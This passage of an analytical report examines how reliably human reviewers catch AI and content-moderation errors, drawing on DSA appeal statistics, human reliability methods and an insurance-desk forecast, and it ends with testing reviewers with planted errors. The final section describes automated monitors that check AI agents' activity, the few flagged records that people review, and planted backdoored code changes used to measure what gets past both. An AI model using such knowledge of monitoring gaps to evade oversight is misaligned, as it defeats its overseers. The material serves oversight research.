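Frequent policy changes make the score harder to interpret. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes moderators who have to memorise complex policies that often change. Suppose a new rule reverses the right decision for 4% of items, and a moderator who was 97% accurate keeps applying the old one. Their true accuracy falls to about 93%. An auditor who has learned the new rule will score them below the 95% target, but one who hasn't will still score them at 97%, and nobody will notice the problem. Errors are therefore probably more common after a policy change, especially in a team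 with high turnover, but none of these studies measured the increase.

Meta estimates how common violations are by having reviewers label samples of content. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. If the new labels are right, the old ones missed about a third of the violations. But the new labels could be too strict, and the estimates alone don't show which set is more accurate.

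### What successful appeals reveal

The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them. That 30% isn't the error rate of human moderators, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they have good reason to dispute, and because software made many of the original decisions. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) warns that a high reversal rate can reflect many mistakes or an effective appeals process, and that a low one can mean good decisions or users who have given up.

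Agarwal and colleagues argue that reversals can still set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Let R be the number of removals that a platform reversed on appeal, and ε the share of those reversals that didn't correct a real mistake, for example because the platform restored a post as a goodwill gesture. Then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

In one illustration, a platform makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. If all the reversals corrected real mistakes, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real corrections. This minimum error rate holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because any mistakes that nobody appealed would only raise it.

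The calculation works only if the reversals come from the same batch of removals and the second reviewer used the same evidence and rules. Even then, it can show that a platform missed its target but not that it met it, because a platform could reduce the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals.

The DSA provides a more independent check by letting users take disputes to certified outside organisations. These organisations overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The organisations reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, and users chose which ones to bring. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the organisations, says platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs to review the vast majority of account suspensions.

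### Published error rates

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The common template, in use since July 2025, includes three measures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, precision is the share of removals that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the software finds. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' first reports under this template, which cover the second half of 2025.

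| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Because almost all posts are harmless, Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still be 100% accurate after rounding. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall removes 520 of them, along with about 22 harmless posts. It misses the other 480, so it makes about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, which is an accuracy of 99.95%.

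TikTok must have used a very different mix of content. For any given precision and recall, accuracy is lowest when the sample contains no harmless posts that the software rightly left up. That minimum is

1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1).

For TikTok this minimum is 91.7%, almost exactly the reported accuracy, so its sample must have contained almost no such posts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the 93.8% as the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. TikTok's recall therefore probably covers only violations that the company eventually found. Snapchat's minimum would be 89.6%, above the 84% accuracy it reported, so its three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. They might be averages over different sets.

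The law permits such differences. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the DSA leaves "accuracy" underspecified. Platforms must explain their methods, but readers can't use the figures to rank platforms. The figures also describe the software, so they don't show how often human moderators catch its mistakes.

Even the counts of decisions can differ between sources. Platforms must submit a record of each decision to a public database and publish summary reports. For the second half of 2025, LinkedIn reported taking about 4 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contains only about 150,000. Snapchat's report lists 2,961 actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, while the database has about 1.76 million. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was more accurate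 in such cases.

### Language cover

A moderator who doesn't know a language well has to rely on translations or on the words that the software highlights, so platforms with few moderators for a language might make more mistakes in it. Testing this would require the number of moderators per reviewed item and the error rate for each language, but the DSA reports don't provide usable figures for either.

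Platforms may count a moderator once for each language they know. Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in it. It also reported that some who work in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a specific language and didn't explain their role. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

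The error rates are also incomplete. At most four of the eight platforms broke them down by language, and X covered only seven of the 24 official languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, which is a poor substitute where people post in several languages. The rates describe automated moderation, so even a clear link with staff numbers would not show that moderators made more mistakes. Having few moderators for a language therefore remains a plausible but untested predictor of missed errors. An organisation that reviews AI outputs in several languages should measure the share of errors caught in each, since an overall figure could hide a very low share in a language that few reviewers know.

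### When software replaces moderators

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook sent many reviewers home and relied more on software. In the following quarter YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos, roughly twice as many as in the quarter before. It reported that the number of appeals and the share that succeeded had both doubled. But YouTube had chosen to remove more doubtful videos while it had fewer people to check them, so the increase can't be attributed to the loss of human judgement alone. Facebook, by contrast, acted on about half as many posts about suicide and self-injury as in the previous quarter, and said that it had fewer reviewers to deal with them.

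The software available now is much better. In one test, the latest language models detected celebrity impersonations better than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. In March 2026, Meta said it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI for moderation. Reviewers' working conditions affect comparisons like Meta's test, because software that beats people who have a few seconds per item may not beat people who have enough time. Impersonations were among the items that the Indian audio moderator skipped to save time.

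It's harder to establish how many moderators AI has replaced. The number of TikTok's EU moderators fell from 6,354 to 5,807 by December 2024, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* suggests that greater use of AI may be the reason. A contractor in Kenya dismissed more than 1,000 workers after losing a contract with Meta, according to a 2026 Guardian article cited in Heyworth's *Wellbeing in Crisis*. Meta may have automated the work or changed suppliers.

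The effect on mistakes is also unclear. Meta estimated in late 2025 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and said its mistake rate then stayed about the same for the rest of the year, apart from a brief increase caused by a bug. But people post hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms each quarter, and wrongly removing 0.1% of 200 billion items would mean 200 million mistakes. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If the models that measure violations miss the same ones as the models that remove them, the measured rate will be too low.

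Automation also changes the work of the remaining moderators. Suppose that 80% of items are easy and take ten seconds each, while the other 20% are hard and take a minute, so the average is 20 seconds. If software takes over all the easy items, the number of items falls by 80% but the moderators' workload falls by only 40%. If the company then cuts its moderators by 80%, those who remain will have only 20 seconds for each decision that takes a minute.

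### What carries over to other workplaces

There is little measured evidence linking moderators' working conditions to their errors. The 2020 figures and Meta's change in reviewer training come closest, but in both cases several things changed at once. The evidence on speed targets, extra steps and rigid instructions comes from interviews with moderators and a few screens that researchers observed. Patent examiners and radiologists also did worse when they had less time, which strengthens the case for giving moderators more.

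The time a reviewer needs depends on the material, so 15 or 20 seconds can't serve as a safe or unsafe limit elsewhere. A moderator may recognise a copied spam message at once, but nobody can check a ten-page contract summary in 20 seconds. Rates of successful appeals don't transfer well either, because someone whose post disappears usually notices and can object, while a patient may never learn that an AI summary left out an earlier scan. The standard of correctness also differs, because a platform can make a post acceptable by changing its policy, but whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on a hospital's policy.

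The moderators' shortcuts are easier to look for in other workplaces. A deployer can read the instructions that supervisors actually send and watch a few reviewers at work. It can also ask someone who did not learn from the same rulebook to judge a sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's decision. If that person often disagrees with decisions that the internal auditor approved, the internal accuracy score is probably too high.

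## Estimating the catch rate from the planned working conditions

A deployer can make a rough forecast of the catch rate before launch, when there are no reviewers to watch or decisions to audit. The staffing plan, the screen design and the written procedure already fix many of the conditions that affect the catch rate. Safety engineers have made similar forecasts for nuclear power plants since the 1970s, using a description of the work to estimate how often people will make mistakes and how often colleagues will catch them.

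Suppose an insurer plans to have an AI recommend whether to pay each claim. It expects 1,000 recommendations a day, 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer must approve or reject each one. A proper check takes four minutes, but the plan provides eight reviewers with 5.5 hours of review time each a day, or about 2.6 minutes per claim.

### Describing the review step

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing such a plan. The deployer first describes the task, including its risks, the AI's known failure modes and how much discretion staff have. The deployer then specifies who oversees the AI, with what tools and authority, which signals they monitor, how they decide and how they can intervene. The deployer specifies this separately for people who review single outputs, people who look for trends across many outputs, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

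The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles of two overseers revealed a risk that each would leave problems for the other to handle. Answering in detail required input from people who work directly with the AI as well as technical and governance experts, so a compliance officer is unlikely to complete the template well alone.

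The template mostly asks for descriptions. A deployer can make the answers easier to compare by pairing each of the five preconditions for oversight with an indicator:

| Precondition | Indicator | The insurer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | Access to material the AI did not write | AI summary on screen, claim file in another program |
| The reviewer detects it | Time allowed ÷ time a proper check takes | 2.6 ÷ 4 minutes, or about two-thirds |
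| The reviewer interprets it correctly | Score without the AI on claims with known answers | Experienced staff, not yet tested |
| The reviewer is able to act | Extra time and approvals needed to reject | None |
| The intervention is feasible | Time before a decision takes effect | Decisions go out the next morning |

The plan should also tell reviewers how to divide their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. These findings come from design workshops, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

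A completed table shows where a plan is weak, but not how much each weakness matters. Suppose one desk has enough time but only the AI's summary, while another has the full claim file but only two-thirds of the necessary time. Each desk fails one of the five items, so a count of failures ranks them equally. The table also doesn't show whether two weaknesses together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Human reliability analysis provides some of the weights a forecast needs.

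### How often checkers miss errors

Human reliability analysis is a family of engineering methods that estimate the probability of human error from working conditions. One of the oldest is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). To use it, an analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step an error probability, adjusts that probability for the conditions, and allows for the chance that someone notices the error in time.

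The 1980 draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) includes estimates of how often a checker misses another person's error. The values in the final 1983 edition may differ.

| Kind of checking | Errors missed | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% | 90% |
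| Routine check without written materials | 20% | 80% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% | 95% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 1% | 99% |
| One person reads out the steps and checks while another acts | 50% | 50% |
| Second checker, for errors the first one missed | 50% | 50% |

The ranges around these values are wide. For a routine check without written materials, the estimated share of missed errors runs from 10% to 90%.

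Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of industrial inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they inspected passively, and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. All three conditions apply at many AI review desks, so 90% is an optimistic starting point. Swain and Guttmann also assumed that the checker can see the error without interpreting anything, as may be the case with a valve in the wrong position. Reviewers can seldom spot a wrong decision on an insurance claim that way.

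People also have to carry out the check as planned. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and then watch the assembler apply it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed this check caught 90% of errors would underestimate the failure rate tenfold. An insurance reviewer who takes the policy terms from the AI's own summary has much the same problem.

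How well even a good checklist works depends on how people use it. The handbook estimates a 50% chance that someone will fail to tick off each step before starting the next, and some of its reviewers thought the true figure was higher. It estimates that people on inspection rounds miss 1% of faults if they tick each item as they look at it, and 10% if they look at several items and then tick them all. A button that approves a whole page of AI recommendations encourages reviewers to look at several and then approve them all.

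Operators forget a single spoken instruction from a supervisor only about once in a thousand times, so supervisors seldom check. When an operator does forget, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor wrongly believes the job is done. Someone who reviews a nearly perfect AI may come to behave similarly.

The handbook gives no credit for a third checker. In one experiment it describes, inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and almost none after the sixth. Even the credit for a second checker may be too high. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy's article, cites a 2020 systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than single-checking.

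### Multipliers for working conditions

THERP's estimates for checkers don't include a separate entry for a shortage of time. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s, does include one. The analyst chooses a generic task with a base error probability P₀ and then lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier E, and the analyst judges what proportion A of its full effect applies, from 0 to 1. The estimate is

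P = P₀ × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

HEART's maximum multiplier for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors is 11. If the base error probability is 2% and the condition applies in full, the estimate is 22%. If the analyst thinks only 40% of the effect applies (A = 0.4), the multiplier falls to 5 and the estimate to 10%. The estimate therefore depends as much on the analyst's choice of A as on the published multiplier.

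A simpler method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human), uses short worksheets. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, reproduce them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The base probability of failure is 1% for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions: time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of equipment and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. For a diagnosis, some of the multipliers are:

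| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Barely adequate time (about two-thirds of what the task normally needs) | 10 |
| Moderately complex task | 2 |
| Highly complex task | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| Poor displays or equipment | 10 |
| Missing or misleading displays or equipment | 50 |
| Poor work processes | 2 |

SPAR-H also adjusts for dependence, meaning that one failure makes the next more likely. If P is the probability of failure without dependence, the probability after an earlier failure is

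- (1 + 19P)/20 for low dependence,
- (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence,
- (1 + P)/2 for high dependence.

### A forecast for the insurance desk

In a review step, the diagnosis is realising that a recommendation is wrong, and the action is rejecting it. The insurer's reviewers have about two-thirds of the time they need, so the time multiplier is 10. Suppose the claims are moderately complex, which adds a multiplier of 2, and all other conditions are normal. The probability of missing an error is then

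0.01 × 10 × 2 + 0.001 = 0.201.

That would mean a catch rate of about 80%, but only if the AI's mistake had no influence on the reviewer. Reviewers in this plan read the AI's recommendation and its summary of the claim, and have to open another program to see anything else. DOE (1993), a standard from the US Department of Energy, describes a similar problem with verifiers who watch an operator work instead of checking the equipment separately afterwards.

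High dependence therefore seems a reasonable assumption for the plan. It raises the miss probability to (1 + 0.201)/2, or about 60%, so the forecast catch rate is about 40%.

If the insurer allows the full four minutes per claim and has reviewers decide from the original claim file before they see the recommendation, the time multiplier falls to 1 and the miss probability without dependence falls to 0.021. With low dependence, the miss probability is (1 + 19 × 0.021)/20, or about 7%. The table shows the effect of each change on the 50 wrong recommendations expected each day.

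| Design | Dependence | Forecast catch rate | Errors passed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | High | 40% | 30 |
| More time only | High | 49% | 25.5 |
| Independent evidence only | Low | 76% | 12 |
| Both | Low | 93% | 3.5 |

The extra time would require 13 reviewers instead of eight, but on its own it would improve the forecast by only nine percentage points. The gain is small because the formula for high dependence keeps the miss probability at 50% or higher. Independent evidence seems to offer a larger gain for less money, but reading the original file probably takes longer than reading a summary, so the insurer may not be able to add independent evidence without also adding time. SPAR-H has a more generous setting for extra time, which divides the probability of a failed diagnosis by ten, but it doesn't apply to this desk because it requires more than 30 minutes.

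SPAR-H provides its dependence formulas for successive human errors in a plant. Treating the AI's wrong recommendation as the first error is an adaptation that nobody has calibrated. The forecast for the original plan is close to the results of the experiments with AI outputs described earlier, in which people caught or noticed between 39% and 58% of the errors. The 93% forecast is far above that range, so the insurer shouldn't rely on it without a test. Some dependence may also remain when reviewers decide first, as it did in the heart-sound trial.

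The predicted catch rate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the less certain judgements. If the claims are highly complex, the catch rate for the original plan falls to 25%. If they are moderately complex and dependence is only moderate, it rises to 68%. Applying the same changes together to the improved design reduces its catch rate from 93% to 81%. The improved design has the higher catch rate under all of these assumptions.

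Extreme conditions can produce odd results. Suppose the desk has barely adequate time and poor displays, each with a multiplier of 10, and all other conditions are normal. The probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 10, or 100%. If work processes are also poor, there are three unfavourable conditions, and the worksheet switches to a formula that keeps the probability below one:

P = 0.01 × M / [0.01 × (M − 1) + 1],

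where M is the product of the multipliers. With M = 200, P is 67%. Adding a third bad condition has apparently improved the desk. An analyst who gets a result like this should conclude that the desk is in serious trouble and ignore the exact percentage.

### When the AI and the reviewer find the same cases hard

Like two human reviewers who work separately, the AI and the reviewer can fail on the same cases even if the reviewer never sees the AI's answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software security, where one AI may write code and another may check it. Let b(x) be the probability that the first makes an error on case x, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses it. Then the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

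average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. The covariance is positive when checkers miss errors more often in the cases that cause more of them.

Suppose half of the insurer's claims are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong on 1% of the easy claims and 9% of the hard ones, so it is wrong on 5% overall. Reviewers would miss 10% of errors in easy claims and 50% in hard ones, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages predicts that errors will get through in 1.5% of claims, or 15 a day. The true figure is

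0.5 × 1% × 10% + 0.5 × 9% × 50% = 2.3%,

or 23 a day. The reviewers miss 46% of the AI's actual errors, because most of those errors are in hard claims.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. Here the ratio is 46/30, or about 1.5. A ratio of one means the failures are independent, and a ratio below one means the checker is especially good at catching what the AI gets wrong. A forecaster working on paper can't calculate this ratio, but can at least use a reviewer's expected performance on the kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, instead of an average over all cases.

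Adding a second AI as a checker may not remove the overlap. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 programs, written independently by people, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. AI models that share training data or a base model could overlap even more. Ghanem's full claim is a hypothesis that AIs building, defending and testing the same software fail together. Conventional software that checks a sum or date against the original record is more likely to be independent for the errors it covers.

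Some nuclear analysts set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, so that multiplying small probabilities across a long chain of checks can't produce an implausibly low risk estimate. A deployer who plans three layers of review could set a similar minimum for the probability that all three miss an error.

### How accurate the forecasts are

In a validation exercise published by Barry Kirwan and colleagues in 1997, 30 British assessors used THERP, HEART or a third method to estimate error probabilities whose true values the researchers knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for rare errors, where it can distinguish one failure in 100 from one in 100,000. It is much less useful for predicting how many errors reviewers will miss, because a factor of ten either side of a 10% forecast covers everything from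 1% to 100%.

Later international and US studies compared analysts' predictions with how real crews performed in control-room simulators. Predictions differed between methods, and also between teams that used the same method. In the insurance example, two analysts using THERP could defensibly choose different catch rates. One might classify the planned desk as a routine check without written materials, which has a catch rate of 80%. The other might classify it as a reader and a checker working together, which has a catch rate of 50%.

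The handbook values may also fit AI review badly. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that most of the values were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the uncertainty ranges reflect subjective judgement. Most of the values concern people following rules. There was relatively little information on errors of interpretation or decision-making, which are the main risk when someone reviews a diagnosis or an insurance claim.

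The values also assume qualified staff with at least six months in their current job and no unusual stress. Under moderately high stress, Bell and Swain double the error probability for simple step-by-step tasks and multiply it by five for tasks that involve decisions or keeping track of several things. An AI reviewer's job could fall into either category, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5. Bell and Swain advise analysts to replace the handbook's numbers whenever they find better data. For an AI deployer, that would include results from its own reviewers, even on a modest number of cases.

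To test these forecasts directly, researchers would score many AI review desks before launch and then measure their catch rates. Gaube and colleagues tested whether their template was usable and helpful, but not whether the answers predicted a catch rate. In March 2026, they still listed how to evaluate the effectiveness of oversight as an open question. Deployers should therefore treat every oversight checklist, including the table above, as unvalidated for predicting catch rates.

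Many employers survey staff about how much priority safety seems to have at work, and use the resulting "safety climate" score to predict injuries. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted injuries. The scores may partly reflect past accidents. The same could happen with AI review if managers score a desk after hearing about its mistakes, so a fair test of a checklist requires scores recorded before anyone knows the results.

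Paper forecasts are more useful for comparing designs and finding weak points. According to its catalogue record, the second purpose of the final THERP handbook, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is to help users recognise equipment, policies and procedures that make errors likely, so that they can improve them. The insurer's most useful result is that, under its assumptions, independent evidence matters more than time.

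The insurer should write down its forecast, the range and the assumption about dependence before it tests reviewers with planted errors. For the original plan, the forecast is 40%, with a range of 25% to 68%. If the reviewers then catch 80%, the insurer has probably overestimated how much the AI's answer influences them, or the planted errors were easier to catch than the AI's real ones. If they catch 15%, hiring five more people is unlikely to be enough.

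## Testing reviewers with planted errors before launch

If the insurer adopts the improved design, with more time per claim and evidence that doesn't come from the AI, it can test the forecast catch rate of 93% before relying on it, by planting known errors among real claims and measuring what share its 13 reviewers catch.

### Building and running the test

The best planted errors are mistakes the AI has made on real claims. To collect them, the insurer can run the AI on recent claims without acting on its recommendations, and have experienced assessors check the results against the full files. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the assessors must check about 2,080 to find 104 errors, which takes about 139 hours at four minutes each. If only 0.5% are wrong, finding that many takes nearly 1,400 hours. The assessors will also overlook some errors, so the collection will over-represent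 those that people can find. Including claims where the right answer emerged later, for example on appeal, partly corrects this bias.

If the insurer has too few real AI errors to plant, it can alter correct outputs. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing real errors with altered outputs, because altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble the AI's own mistakes. An alteration can also be too small or too large to be a useful test, since a careful reviewer might reasonably accept a payment that is $5 too high, and almost anyone would notice one that is 100 times too high.

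The assessors then grade each error by the harm it could cause and how hard it is to find. Hofer and Schwaninger's study of airport screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), recommends using many representative items and allowing for their difficulty. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. They will catch 70% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 82% at work if only a fifth of the AI's real errors are hard.

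Next, the insurer mixes the errors into normal work at the planned pace. With 1,000 claims a day, each of the 13 reviewers handles about 385 in a working week, and eight of these can be planted. The planted claims need plausible dates and reference numbers, and they should arrive at random times, including the last hour of a shift. Neither the reviewers nor their supervisors should know which claims are tests. Reviewers should get feedback only at the end, since those who learn during the week that they missed something will probably become more careful.

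The software records which planted errors the reviewers stop. To measure false rejections, it also records their decisions on claims where the assessors have confirmed that the AI was right. Suppose the reviewers catch 92 of the 104 planted errors (88%) and wrongly reject 9 of 300 correct recommendations (3%). The insurer can then estimate how many decisions would be wrong with and without the review step:

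| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors that take effect | 50 | 5.8 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 0 | 28.5 |
| Total | 50 | 34.3 |

The reviewers stop most of the AI's errors but also reject some correct recommendations, so the total number of wrong decisions falls by only about a third. Review reduces the total only if the share of recommendations wrongly rejected, (1 − p) × f, is smaller than the share of errors caught, p × d, which here means a false rejection rate below about 4.7%. The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful, especially if a colleague looks at rejected recommendations before a decision goes out.

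### How many planted errors a test needs

A team with catch rate d will catch n planted errors in a row with probability dⁿ, if the results are independent. A test with no misses therefore shows with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least d when

dⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a catch rate of 80%, this takes 14 errors, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. A test that allows some misses has to be larger:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | No misses allowed | One miss | Two misses |
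|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 errors | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 errors | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 errors | 93 | 124 |

The smallest tests need few planted errors but often fail good teams. A team that catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 14 in a row, so it would usually fail a test that requires 14 catches with no misses to show a catch rate of at least 80%. The insurer should choose the number of errors and the permitted misses before the test starts, or it will be tempted to stop when the results so far suit it.

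For the insurer's result of 92 out of 104, a confidence interval is more informative. If s is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96, an approximate 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives a range of 81% to 93%. The insurer can be fairly confident that its reviewers catch more than 80% of errors like these. The forecast of 93% is at the top of the range, so it was probably a little optimistic.

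### Why clustered results need more errors

The calculation treats the 104 results as independent, but results from the same reviewer or for the same kind of error tend to be alike. If the results fall into groups of m, and r is the correlation within a group, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent results.

For reviewers, r may be small. Data from the airport screeners described below imply a correlation of about 0.02 between results from the same screener. At that value, 104 errors spread over 13 reviewers provide as much information as about 90 independent ones. This adjustment matters if the insurer wants to predict how people it hasn't tested will perform, such as next year's recruits. If the same 13 people will do all the reviewing, the test already includes the differences between them.

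Clustering by error type can matter more, because some kinds of mistake are far harder to catch than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with AI-written code. Suppose the insurer's 104 errors are four variants each of 26 kinds of mistake, with a correlation of 0.3 within each kind. They then provide about as much information as 55 independent errors, and the lower end of the interval drops from 81% to 77%. Adding new kinds of mistake would help much more than adding variants of the old ones.

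Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each type of fault, with intervals, because a reviewer may be good at catching one type and poor at another. But even 14 errors for each of 26 types would require 364 planted errors, so most organisations will have to report separate results only for the few types that could do the most harm.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long tested their security screeners this way. A threat image projection system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

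Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fictional images. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The scores therefore reflect a real ability, but a screener who finds 90% of the fictional weapons will probably find a smaller share of real ones.

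It's less clear whether the fictional images make screeners better. They are meant to counter the prevalence effect by making threats less rare, and to give screeners feedback they rarely get from real threats. Detection of the fictional items rose over the four years. But the airport had to replace only about a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They also had no comparison group without the system. The laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit is real, though mostly for targets that resemble the planted ones.

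Covert tests in the United States have produced much worse results. In 2015, ABC News reported that Department of Homeland Security undercover teams got past checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that checkpoints failed more than half of later tests, and their source said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". According to Bach (2017), in *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons*, the investigators used mock knives, guns and explosives, and the faults lay with screeners, their equipment or their procedures.

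These figures come from leaks. GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed the TSA's covert testing in 2019 but left the results out of its public report because they were classified or sensitive. Catch rates depend on how hard the testers make the errors to find, so the 79% detection rate in Europe can't be compared directly with the 4% rate in the 2015 American tests. The American teams set out to beat the system and tested the whole checkpoint, while the European figure covers only items hidden in bags that went through the X-ray machine.

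Fictional images can't replace covert tests, because they don't test hand searches. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that no fictional item is present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A person reviewing AI outputs could make the same mistake if the software showed that a doubtful output was not a test.

### Testing automated and human review together

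At some AI companies, automated monitors check the work of AI agents first, and people see only a small part of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

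A test of the human reviewers alone could miss the weakest part of such a system. If monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, a filter passes half of those to people, and people catch 80% of what they see, the system stops only 36% of the flaws. Even if people caught every flaw they saw, the system would stop only 45%.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have run tests of this kind on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. They found no published tests of this kind for the human reviewers behind those monitors. As precedents, they cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

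### Objections to planted errors

Planting errors makes errors more common, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them than they would in normal work. At the insurer, the planted claims raise the error rate only from 5% to about 7%. If the AI were wrong 0.5% of the time, the same planting rate would make errors about five times as common. The insurer could then plant one claim in 200, which would only double the error rate, but the test would take 21 working days instead of five. The insurer could also keep planting errors permanently, as airports do, so that reviewers always work under the conditions they were tested in.

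Reviewers may also recognise that an error was planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied this problem at airports by showing 600 projected images to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the fictional item looked artificial, for example because it lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. They estimate that these flaws raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the least cluttered bags had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by about ten points. For an insurer, this suggests that planting errors in short, simple claims could distort the result more than an occasional error that looks artificial.

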